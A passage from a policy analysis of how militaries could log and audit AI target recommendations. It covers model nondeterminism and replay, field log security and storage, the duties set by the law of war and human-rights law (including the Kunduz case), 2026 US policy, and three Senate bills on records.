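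The databases will have changed too. If staff have since added the building to the no-strike list, a rerun against the live list will produce a different result from Tuesday's. The date can also change the result. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that one model's standard template inserted the current date into every prompt. When the tests ran past midnight, this alone caused disagreement on up to 38 percent of prompts.

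Software can also carry over hidden information from one step to the next. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tried to replay 71 failed runs of AI agents. They reproduced 42 by restoring all the declared settings, and 68 when they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction. Most of the difference was in printed output, and the gap shrank from 26 runs to four when they compared only test results and database changes.

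Language models add their own randomness because they normally choose each piece of text partly by chance. An engineer can record the seed, the starting point of the random numbers, or set the model's "temperature" to zero so that it always takes the most likely option. Neither guarantees identical output, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0 but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to the way servers group requests from different users. The size of the group affects the order of additions, so an analyst's query could get one answer on a quiet night and another during an offensive. In the lab's test, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts. After the engineers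 made the order independent of the group size, all 1,000 were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers added this method to their software, which many organisations use to run language models.

That solves the problem on one type of processor. Cooper and colleagues ran three small language models at temperature zero on three generations of Nvidia chips. Depending on the model and the test, between 31 and 100 percent of problems produced different text on at least two of the chips. When the team made the layers that do most of the calculation add numbers in a set order, the disagreement fell to zero in eleven of twelve combinations and to 0.08 percent in the other. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a method for a single type of chip that needs less computation. It checks the fast output against a fixed calculation,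 and only for requests that need to be repeatable. A military could reserve this check for target recommendations.

Image detectors may be easier to replay than text generators. A rounding difference that changes one word of a text can alter everything after it, but a detector that returns 0.8699 instead of 0.8700 has, for practical purposes, made the same recommendation. Small differences do matter near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8000, a building that scores exactly that on one chip might score slightly lower on another and never reach the analyst. None of these experiments used military software, but they suggest that exact replay is feasible if engineers prepare for it before the decision. Without that preparation, the stored output is the best evidence of what the reviewer received, and a different result on replay doesn't prove tampering.

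### Recording in the field

Most of this research assumes a data centre with a reliable network, but a forward headquarters may lose its connection for hours. Its computers can keep chaining and signing records and upload them later, but until then no outside party receives new hashes. If a shell destroys the computers, any records not yet uploaded are lost. A radio link too weak for images can still carry a 32-byte hash, so the unit should send its latest hash first and the records when it has the bandwidth. If the computers are then destroyed, the hash will at least prove that a log existed.

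Clocks drift, and machines that cannot receive a time signal drift further apart. If a drone's clock runs two minutes fast, an image taken at 14:05 will be stamped 14:07, and the analyst who approved the building at 14:06 will seem to have done so without it. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built numbers events as well as timestamping them, which establishes their order on one machine. To show the order across machines, each record can include the hash of the material it responds to. Nobody can compute the hash of an image that does not yet exist, so an approval containing that hash must have come after the image, even if the timestamps are wrong. Differences between clocks do not affect the 42 seconds as long as both times came from the analyst's terminal.

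The parts of one record may also belong to different organisations. For the building, a satellite company might hold the original image, the integrator that assembled the system might hold the screen log, the model supplier would know what changed in detector 5.2, and the command would have the approval. The prototype for tracking objects in orbit linked the parts within one system by giving every message an identifier. Separate organisations would all have to store the same identifier and agree on what it refers to.

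Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which an AI agent emails documents for a firm, and separate teams keep the agent, approval and mail gateway logs. For one email, all three logs show the same recipient and attachment hash, so an auditor can confirm that a person approved it. For another, the agent's entry has no identifier, and the approval log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. Zhao calls this second case "undecidable" because the approval may have existed. An inquiry into a strike should treat a missing file the same way and report the loss as a separate failure.

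Organisations may refuse to share whole logs, so Ojewale and colleagues propose that each publish a signed pointer instead, with the record's location, hashes of the relevant files and a few harmless details. The supplier could then confirm, for example, that detector 5.2 was in use on Tuesday without revealing its training data. But a pointer is useless once the supplier has deleted the record or gone bankrupt. The shortest retention period among the four organisations determines how long the decision stays traceable, so the contracts should set one period for all of them.

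### If an enemy captures the log

The strongest military objection to decision records is that the enemy might read them. A captured log could reveal which places the army watches, how old its images are, what threshold it uses and who its analysts are. Rejected recommendations might be the most useful part to the enemy, because they show what causes the detector to make mistakes and so how to hide from it.

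A computer at the front can encrypt each record with a public key, while the private key needed to decrypt it stays at a distant headquarters. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. In their scheme, however, anyone who obtains the key for a batch can decrypt everything in it. aiAuthZ deletes the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the hash chain can still be verified.

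These measures don't protect a computer that the enemy seizes while it is unlocked. They also leave a central archive that spies and hackers would want to break into, and losing years of well-organised records would be worse than losing scattered files. Separate keys for each operation would limit the damage. The computers that would create the records already hold the images, target folders and lists, so the additional exposure at the front seems modest. The risk of capture or theft is a good reason to keep readable copies away from the fighting, but a much weaker reason to keep no records.

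A commander could destroy keys to hide evidence. A legal hold, which orders a stop to the routine deletion of material that an inquiry or court may need, would therefore have to cover the keys as well as the files. Someone outside the unit should keep a second set of keys.

### How much of the input to keep

At 5 GB a day, the records would take up about 1.8 TB a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. An hour of video from one drone at 5 megabits per second takes up 2.25 GB (5 × 3,600 ÷ 8 = 2,250 MB), so a day of records takes up as much space as a little over two hours of that video.

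| Kept for each of 1,000 recommendations a day | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MB record | 5 GB | 1.8 TB |
| Record and a 30-second clip | 24 GB | 8.7 TB |
| Record and an hour of video | 2.3 TB | 823 TB |

The 5 MB can hold a screenshot and a few compressed images, but only eight seconds of video. A military can easily afford to keep the frames the model processed and a short clip for every recommendation, including the rejected ones. Keeping an hour of video for each recommendation would be expensive, although recommendations from the same feed could share one copy.

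A sensible compromise would be to keep the full hour of video only for recommendations that lead to a strike. If fifty of the thousand do, that adds about 113 GB a day, or 41 TB a year. The system should save this video automatically at the time of the strike, because a complaint about civilian deaths may arrive months later, after routine deletion. The full hour would also show things the software did not detect, such as a family entering the building twenty minutes before the detector flagged it, which a clip starting at the detection would miss.

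The file kept for replay has to be the original image, because compressing it again to save space would change its hash and perhaps the model's score. For a very large satellite image, the record could keep the cropped section that the detector processed, with a pointer to the full image in the archive.

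## What do existing laws and military policies already require?

No treaty on the conduct of war expressly requires an army to record why it chose a target, but some treaties require other records. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, states must record details of the prisoners they take and the enemy dead they find, and a later protocol on mines requires them to record where they lay minefields. The closest rule, in a 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions, requires states to record their use of explosive weapons, as far as practicable, so that clearance teams can find the duds. Its annex lists the areas targeted and the number and type of munitions among the details to record. For the invented building, such a record might show only the location and that one bomb of a certain type was used, without the reason for the strike.

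The negotiators evidently knew how to write a recording duty when they wanted one, so it is harder to argue that the targeting rules imply one. Still, several of those rules are difficult to follow without records.

### Duties that might imply a record

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, the most serious war crimes in those treaties, and bring them to trial. The 1977 Additional Protocol I adds certain unlawful attacks on civilians to the list. Its Articles 86 and 87 require states to suppress all other breaches, and require commanders to prevent, stop and report breaches by their subordinates. A commander who can't find out what the analysts approved will struggle to meet this duty. But the law of war lets states choose how to investigate and has no explicit rule on which evidence they must collect, as a Just Security article on war-crimes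 investigations points out. The International Committee of the Red Cross's recommendation to use "all feasible means" is not binding. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, although many of its rules bind them as customary law.

The duty to take precautions supports a stronger inference, because it applies before the attack. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), a Texas National Guard officer's analysis of AI in artillery duels, quotes the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, whose list of precautions includes reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals and when fresh information arrives. If staff validated a target a year before the war, nobody can review it properly without knowing what evidence they used and how old it was. An army that stores targets therefore needs a record of the sources and dates of its inputs to take this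 precaution. This reasoning doesn't extend to the confidence score or to the analyst's 42 seconds. The field for the attack's result has even less support, because the law generally doesn't require a damage assessment after an attack, as the same analysis notes.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this rule covers software that only makes recommendations. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) argues that it does, and that one review before deployment may not be enough, because models change and operators find new purposes for them. Project Maven, for example, began as a tool for analysing video, and its users later applied it to targeting.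 A legal adviser could notice such a shift only by comparing the version and purpose approved in the review with those in actual use. Article 36 is therefore a reason to keep a log of model versions and how units use them.

A formal review file is of limited use to an investigator who needs to know about one recommendation, because it describes a type of system. Assaad and Dorsey concede that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass such a review, since the greater difficulty is how an army uses them.

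### The Kunduz airstrike

Human rights law adds a duty to investigate deaths. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights reads it as requiring an effective investigation when agents of the state kill someone. In *Al-Skeini v. the United Kingdom* (2011), a case on civilian deaths during the British occupation of Basra, the Court called this an obligation "not of result, but of means". Opinio Juris' *Germany before the European Court of Human Rights* (2020) quotes the passage. The investigation must be capable of establishing whether the force was justified, and the authorities must take "the reasonable steps available to them to secure the evidence".

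The European Court of Human Rights applied this duty to an airstrike in *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), which includes a detailed timeline of the night. On 3 September 2009, insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base at Kunduz. At 12:15 a.m. a surveillance aircraft found the tankers, and its video showed numerous people around them. An informant told the Germans by telephone that all of them were insurgents. The aircraft left because it was low on fuel, and headquarters would replace it only if troops were in contact with the enemy. At about 1 a.m. the German commander, Colonel K., declared that they were, although they were not. Two American F-15s arrived, and their pilots suggested flying low to scatter the crowd, but the colonel refused and ordered them to bomb the tankers. They dropped two 500-pound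 bombs at 1:49 a.m., killing Abdul Hanan's two sons, aged twelve and eight, among others.

German investigators reached the sandbank almost eleven hours later and found a few wrecked cars and no bodies. Most of the physical evidence was gone, so the case depended heavily on material that already existed. The German federal prosecutor mainly had to clarify what the colonel had believed and how many people had died. He had the aircraft's video, minutes of the radio traffic with the pilots, and testimony from the people in the command centre to help establish what the colonel had believed. He found that this evidence supported the colonel's account that he had expected to hit only insurgents, and closed the case in April 2010.

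None of this material established how many people died. An Afghan commission counted 99 dead, a United Nations list had 109 names, and Germany paid the families of 91. The prosecutor thought about 50 people had probably been killed or injured. These figures come from the extracts in *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, which Rešlová prepared for a Red Cross casebook.

Hanan took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that its investigation had been ineffective. The Court held that Germany had to investigate the strike, even though it took place abroad during active hostilities, because Germany had exclusive jurisdiction over its soldiers for serious crimes and both the law of war and German law already required an investigation. The judges found unanimously that the investigation had met the standard, according to the Court's press release, which Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen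 zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021) reproduces. They did see it as a flaw that members of the colonel's own unit had carried out the first inspection of the site and that the colonel had taken some part in the inquiry. But civilian prosecutors had overall responsibility and had also reviewed evidence that nobody could have tampered with, including an audio recording, as the Nuhanovic Foundation's *2021 European Court of Human Rights Grand Chamber Hanan vs Germany* reports.

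The informant's reports were the least well documented input. A German captain had at least seven calls with the informant, and only he and the interpreter heard what the informant said. The published list of evidence includes the aircraft's video and the radio minutes but no recording of those calls. The prosecutor relied on the captain's account and on the fact that the informant had been accurate a few days earlier.

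If software had proposed the tankers as a target, the colonel might have relied on its recommendation instead of the informant's report. An investigator would then need the stored output and a record of what the screen showed to find out what the colonel had learned from it. Calibration data for the software's score would serve the same purpose as the informant's record of past accuracy.

### Does a duty to investigate imply a duty to record?

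When a machine-learning model has proposed the target, investigators may need the model's inputs, its version and a record of what the operator saw on screen to establish whether the force was justified. A state that fields the software without storing these seems to breach its duty to investigate effectively even before anyone dies, because it has made such an investigation impossible.

The last step is doubtful. The Court requires authorities to take the steps "available" to them, and they can't secure evidence that never existed. In *Hanan*, it accepted an investigation in which a crucial input rested on one officer's testimony. Read literally, the cases require a state, once it learns of a suspicious death, to preserve the evidence it has and look for more.

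The same Court has inferred a duty to record detentions. In *Kurt v. Turkey* (1998), a man had disappeared after soldiers detained him. The Court held that failing to record a detention, including its date, place and reasons and the officer responsible, was incompatible with the right to liberty, although the Convention has no clause on custody registers. A lawyer for the families in the invented building could similarly argue that the state decided to use force against a particular place, that only the state knows why, and that the right to life means little without a record.

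The analogy is imperfect because a prisoner is wholly in the state's power and a guard usually has time to fill in a register, while soldiers under fire may have only seconds. Time pressure is a much weaker objection to automatic logging, but it still matters somewhat when a reviewer has to type reasons. The inference therefore seems plausible, especially for automatic logs, but no court appears to have applied it to targeting, and the Convention does not bind the United States or Israel.

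Even a strict duty to preserve evidence may start too late. On 27 November 2009, twelve weeks after the Kunduz strike, the German prosecutor asked the armed forces for their findings. The delay did little damage to the video evidence, because the strike was notorious within hours and the military police had already submitted a report with footage on 9 September. After a strike that attracts less attention, routine deletion may erase the records before the authorities look for them, even if they take every reasonable step.

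### What governments have promised

Defence ministries have made their own commitments on traceability, mostly since 2020.

| Policy | Key wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles for AI (2020), "traceable" | "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation" | Pentagon policy |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons (2012, revised 2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Binding inside the Pentagon; under revision |
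| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" | More than 50 states have endorsed it; not legally binding |
| NATO principles of responsible use (2021) | "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Political commitment by the allies |
| UK principles (2022), which the directive JSP 936 (2024) puts into practice | "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | JSP 936 is mandatory within the Ministry of Defence |
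| Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021) | "How are the actions of AI recorded?" | Technical report, not binding |

Most of this wording concerns how engineers build a system. A military could satisfy the American principle with excellent development files for detector 5.2 and still have no record of what the detector proposed on Tuesday at 14:06. Only "relevant" personnel are entitled to audit the system, a group that may include an inspector general but is unlikely to include a court or a bereaved family. NATO's and Britain's wording is even looser. JSP 936 requires parts of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, so an investigator would at least know whom to ask.

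The Australian question comes closest to describing a decision record, but it is only a prompt for designers. In *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, Devitt and Copeland (2021) noted that Australia had not adopted an AI governance framework for its whole defence organisation. It had committed to Article 36 reviews of all new weapons, and under its voluntary civilian principles, the people responsible for each phase of an AI system should be identifiable.

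Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed of the American policies, but it was written for weapons. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out potential targets to an operator. It is less clear whether the definition covers software at a headquarters, which may pass recommendations to many different weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat such a software-driven chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would make it subject to the directive's reviews.

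Those reviews would still not provide a decision record. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before deployment. This approval covers the system rather than individual targets. The directive also requires human judgement, but a commander can meet that requirement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In that case, there may be no approval of an individual target to record.

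### What remains of US policy after the changes of 2026

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes a framework that required agencies to inventory their high-impact uses of AI each year. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the new memorandum reversed multiple Biden-era oversight requirements.

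The memorandum's accountability section deals with free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and the privacy of Americans. Commanders remain responsible for protecting those interests. The memorandum does not require anyone to record individual targeting decisions, and nobody can enforce it in court.

A clause meant to stop suppliers from degrading or disabling software during a war might also help investigators. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system on which US forces depend "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". If someone files the approvals, the government should know which model version was in use on a given day. The memorandum also called for a governance policy for AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and a classified annex, both within 90 days, so some recordkeeping rules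 may exist that are not public.

The new memorandum doesn't rescind the 2020 principles by name, and those principles did not come from Biden's memorandum. Federal law also refers to ethical principles. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which orders the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models, covering documentation, testing and compliance with ethical principles. The assessment applies to every major system in operational use with at least 500 users a year, and Maven has many times that number. The framework isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major systems. Congress set no threshold that a model must meet, and the law is about models in general, so a unit could comply without saving any recommendations.

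The political mood is a reason to doubt how much weight the principles carry. Basumallik and colleagues quote the defense secretary's January 2026 AI strategy, which states that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". A commander who reads that strategy is unlikely to prioritize logging.

Directive 3000.09 remains in force until the Pentagon replaces it. The memorandum allowed 90 days for an update, or until early September. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the revision as a future event in late July, and no new text appears to have come out since. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days whenever it waives the directive, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. This creates a record of exceptions to policy, but not of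 targets. Bills now before Congress would go further.

Three more general sets of rules also remained in force after the June memorandum, at least on paper. Four days after it, the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, issued a policy on how its officials may cite casualty figures. That policy, *Directive-type Memorandum 26-001* (2026), lists among its references the directive on the law of war programme, the 2023 instruction on civilian harm and the instruction on records management, and it requires staff to retain records under the last of these. The citations are good evidence that the department regarded all three as current on 9 June, but not that it had the staff or the will to apply them.

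### Public-records law and targeting data

The records instruction implements the Federal Records Act, which comes closer than any of the policies above to requiring agencies to document targeting decisions. The act covers information in any form, classified or not, that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and keeps, or ought to keep, as evidence of its decisions and operations. The head of each agency must create records containing "adequate and proper documentation" of the agency's decisions and essential transactions. Under the act's regulations, these records should allow "a proper scrutiny by the Congress". A decision to bomb a building seems clearly covered by these requirements.

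The act doesn't list the fields a record must contain, so the agency makes the first judgement about whether its own documentation is adequate. A Pentagon lawyer might argue that the thin record, "Building 4471, Tuesday 14:06, approved", is adequate when kept with the target folder. A critic could reply that Congress can't scrutinise an approval without knowing what the software proposed and what the analyst looked at.

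The rules on deletion are clearer. An agency may destroy records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. One general schedule allows staff to delete "intermediary" records, meaning those used only to produce a later record, once they are no longer needed. The schedule excludes material that provides evidence of decision-making, so a records officer would be wrong to treat the detector's output for the invented building as intermediary just because the target folder came later. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a detection that an analyst dismissed after one second. A supplier's copy of an old model version may fall outside the act unless the contract gives the government control of it.

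The Federal Records Act is also difficult for outsiders to enforce. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that private parties cannot sue under it to recover records that an official has removed. The agency, the Archivist and the Attorney General are responsible for recovering them. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request existing records, but it doesn't require agencies to create them, and it exempts properly classified material. ProPublica and the Seattle Times reported in 2012 that many US Army units had lost or destroyed field records from Iraq and Afghanistan, although the Federal Records Act applied throughout both wars.

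British law is weaker on this point because the Public Records Act 1958 requires departments to select and safeguard records of lasting value but imposes no general duty to create them. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 allows the Ministry of Defence to withhold information whose release would be likely to harm the country's defence or its armed forces, subject to a public-interest test.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act is more specific. It requires providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic event logging once the rules for those systems apply. For software that identifies people at a distance by their faces or other biometric traits, the log must include the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. But Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army could use similar software to find targets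 without keeping such a log.

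## What new recordkeeping duties have been proposed?

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress created in 2018, argued in its 2021 final report that a tribunal should be able to re-create events from audit trails, which are chronological logs of what a system and its users did. The commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons. But it also wanted people to remain accountable for what such systems do, which is difficult if nobody can later establish what happened.

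Re-creating events is a demanding standard because the members of a tribunal were not there, may meet years later and have to choose between competing accounts. For the invented building, they would need to know what the software proposed, what the analyst's screen showed and what the analyst did in those 42 seconds. A log that a unit keeps for its own use can leave out much of this, because its readers know the software and can ask a colleague.

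Congress has not enacted that standard. In the first eight days of June 2026, three Democratic senators introduced bills that would make part of it law.

### Three Senate bills

Kirsten Gillibrand, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff have each introduced a bill that contains a clause on records. Gillibrand's is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act*, Kelly's is the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and Schiff's is the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act*, or HALO.

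| | Gillibrand (S. 4656) | Kelly (S. 4682) | Schiff's HALO (S. 4697) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that supports lethal targeting, expressly including target recommendation | Autonomous weapons and any "artificial intelligence capability" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to propose, rank or engage targets |
| Content | Not listed | Relevant target selection data, decision logic, operators' actions | Much the same, plus the accountable commander |
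| Standard of detail | Enough for oversight, investigation and after-action review, "as appropriate to the application" | Enough for review after an engagement, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Enough for review after an engagement, without a qualifier |
| Retention period | None stated | None stated | None stated, only "ongoing maintenance" |
| Access | Armed services committees receive notices and briefings | Defence committees receive classified briefings twice a year | Cleared Pentagon staff can audit the technology; three committees in each chamber receive reports |
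| Consequence of a breach | No approval for deployment | None stated | The Pentagon must stop using the system, but may offer a justification for continuing |

Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from deploying software that recommends targets for lethal operations until a senior official had determined in writing that the software met eight requirements, including a mechanism for logging, auditing and retaining records. The official would have to rank at least as high as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

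Before approving the software, the official checks that it can keep adequate logs, but the bill doesn't require anyone to keep the log of a particular recommendation. A unit that switched logging off during an offensive would defeat the purpose of the approval, yet the bill sets out no consequence for doing so. Another of the eight requirements, continuous monitoring after deployment, might reveal the missing logs.

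A bigger problem is that the bill has no procedure for reviewing targeting software already in use when it becomes law, such as Maven. The bill does address existing contracts elsewhere. It would require companies that supply the Pentagon with the most capable AI models to report security incidents, and would give the Pentagon 90 days to add that duty to old contracts. A government lawyer could infer from this that Congress left out existing targeting software on purpose. A major new version of Maven might count as a new deployment, but the bill doesn't define how large a change has to be.

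The duty on suppliers could help investigators. A company would have to report within 72 hours any tampering with a model's training data, its system prompts or the way it receives updates. An investigator might learn from such a report that a model had changed without authorisation a week before it proposed a target, a change that the unit's own log might not include. The duty would apply only to suppliers of models that the defense secretary designates as "frontier", so the supplier of an ordinary image detector might be exempt.

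Kelly's bill would require the systems themselves to maintain records of the listed items. On paper, it has the widest scope of the three because it doesn't define "artificial intelligence capability". It also has the weakest wording, because every design requirement, including this one, applies only "to the maximum extent practicable". A programme manager could argue that it was impracticable to store the inputs, or to keep a log on a tablet near the front line. That argument would be weak for the basic record, which needs little storage, but stronger for an hour of accompanying drone video. The bill gives nobody outside the Pentagon a way to contest the claim.

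Kelly, a former Navy pilot, also proposes a central repository for incidents and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting. Staff would have to report cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if no attack followed. A report of Friday's rejection of the invented building might have reached the repository, and perhaps the analyst who approved the building on Tuesday. But someone would have had to recognise the rejection as a near miss, which may be unlikely when analysts reject dozens of recommendations a day. The clause also shows signs of hasty drafting, such as a reference to "artificial incident capabilities".

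HALO has the firmest wording. Each system it covers "shall" create and maintain records, with no exception for cases where this is impracticable. Before the Pentagon fields a system, three senior officials must verify that it provides "secure logging to enable traceability". Semi-autonomous weapons that cannot operate autonomously are exempt from that review, although they are the weapons most likely to act on a recommendation that a person has approved. They must still keep records, but nobody has to check the log's security before they enter service.

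HALO would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the defense secretary would then have another 180 days to review the systems in use and attest to Congress which of them comply. The secretary must "immediately cease all use" of any that do not. The same paragraph requires a plan for fixing each non-compliant system, which may include a justification for "continued use of the system pending remediation". It is hard to see how both provisions can apply. The bill also requires a report every six months on non-compliant systems in the field, with the legal justification for keeping them there, so its drafters evidently expected some to stay in use.

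### Does targeting software count as a weapon system?

HALO applies to systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets" in support of decisions on the use of force. That is close to the definition of a target recommendation. However, the software must be part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system, and the bill does not define "weapon system". It also exempts systems that are not weapon systems, unarmed platforms such as surveillance drones, and systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets.

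A lawyer could argue that HALO covers the software that flagged the building, because the drafters are unlikely to have chosen the words "recommend" and "prioritize" if they had only missiles in mind. The bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also includes cueing potential targets to an operator, which headquarters software can do. In Maven, the user can also go from a recommendation to a strike order in the same interface, so the software is at least closely connected to the weapon.

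The opposing argument seems stronger for software that only analyses. An armed drone can recommend targets to its pilot, so the word "recommend" still has a meaning in the bill even if the bill doesn't cover headquarters software. And if every tool that proposed targets counted as a weapon system, the exception for systems that are not weapon systems would exclude little. The table gives the most likely reading for four kinds of software.

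| Software | Gillibrand | Kelly | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that only marks objects in video from an unarmed drone | Covered if it supports lethal targeting | Probably covered | Probably excluded |
| Headquarters tool that ranks buildings as targets | Covered | Probably covered | Probably excluded |
| Platform that ranks targets and sends strike orders | Covered | Probably covered | Arguable |
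| Armed drone that proposes targets to its pilot | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |

Kelly's column reads "probably" because the bill's title, definitions and headings are mostly about weapons, so a court might take "artificial intelligence capability" to mean only AI inside a weapon. The bill's plain wording favours the wider reading, since it repeatedly lists such capabilities in addition to autonomous weapons.

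Gillibrand avoids most of this dispute by describing what the software is used for, but her wording leaves room for argument about what counts as "lethal". A commander who bombed an empty bridge at night might claim the operation was not meant to kill anyone. That claim would be hard to defend for most strikes with explosive weapons.

HALO's exceptions do not apply to its section on reports, which covers any AI that the Pentagon uses. That section would require the secretary to send Congress after-action reports twice a year on significant operational uses of AI, with a detailed account of incidents that killed or injured civilians. If a headquarters tool had proposed the invented building, the secretary would have to give Congress a detailed account of the deaths, but HALO would not require the tool to keep the records needed to write it.

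### What an investigator would find

Even if Congress passed all three bills and they applied to the software behind the hypothetical strike, the contents of the file would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted a few phrases.

"Target selection data" should include the nine-month-old image and the two intelligence reports, and probably the score of 0.87. Detector 5.2 and the lowered threshold might come under "decision logic", but none of the clauses mentions a model version. The clauses also don't cover the screen or last week's image, which the analyst could have opened but did not. Because that image played no part in selecting the target, a unit could leave it out of the file and still claim to have complied.

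Neither Kelly nor Schiff defines an operator, so it is unclear whose actions count as "human operator actions". The term normally means the person who controls a weapon or system. It could include an imagery analyst who clicks "approve", but is less likely to include the lawyer who advised on the strike. HALO also requires the record to name a "designated commander", the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system. If a whole regional command shares the software, that may be a four-star general who knows nothing about building 4471. Naming the commander would establish who is formally accountable, but would do little to show who examined the evidence.

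Both bills are meant to support "post-engagement" review, meaning review after an attack. A narrow reading would let the military delete recommendations that a reviewer rejected, because they didn't lead to an attack. The purposes of Gillibrand's bill, oversight and investigation, are broad enough to cover rejected recommendations, although the bill doesn't mention them.

No bill sets a retention period. The ordinary schedules for federal records would presumably apply, and an agency can propose short ones. Complaints about a strike can arrive months later and prosecutions years later, so without a minimum retention period, the required records could be destroyed before an inquiry needs them.

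None of the bills sets a penalty for a missing record or gives bereaved families a right to see one. Congress would have to rely on its control of funding, as it did in the defense act for fiscal 2026, which withheld a quarter of the defense secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon provided unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. Withholding funds can get existing records released, but it can't recover what a screen showed if nobody saved it.

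Most of these faults would be easy to fix. A single clause could combine Gillibrand's description of the software, HALO's mandatory "shall" and Kelly's coverage of near misses. It would also need to list the fields to be recorded, explicitly mention rejected recommendations and set a minimum retention period. Because a list of fields in the statute would soon become outdated, Congress could instead order the Pentagon to publish one by a fixed date and explain any omissions to the armed services committees.

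### The defence bill for 2027

Bills on military policy seldom pass on their own. Their sponsors usually try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces and has passed every year for more than six decades. The timing of HALO suggests that the three senators had this in mind. Schiff introduced it a week before the Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version of the act, *Senate Bill 4784*, on 15 June. Gillibrand and Kelly both sit on that committee, as does its senior Democrat, Jack Reed, who backs another bill on military AI, the RAIDA Act, with Senator Chris Coons.

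The Senate committee included rules on AI and autonomous weapons in its bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Sections 1647 and 1653 of that bill and sections 1502 and 1524 of the House committee's version are the provisions to compare with the final text.

The war in Iran then complicated the passage of both versions. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version on 14 July in protest at the administration's handling of the war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The House passed its version eight days later by 216 to 212, mostly along party lines, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voting bill to it before sending it to the Senate. AI was not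 the main issue in either dispute.

In the latest news, from 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune said that the defence bill had "come together" and could pass if it were attached to a temporary spending measure to keep the government open after 11 December, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. Thune said that a text could appear over the weekend of 5 December, but that the parties were still negotiating. They had not settled whether the package would block money for offensive operations against Iran, and it was unclear whether President Trump and House Republicans would accept such a limit. Until the negotiators publish a text, outsiders cannot know whether the bill still includes a records duty.

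Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will control the House after that date, which should make it easier to get a records clause into the next House version. The president would still have to sign the result, or two thirds of both chambers would have to override his veto.

### Proposals outside the United States

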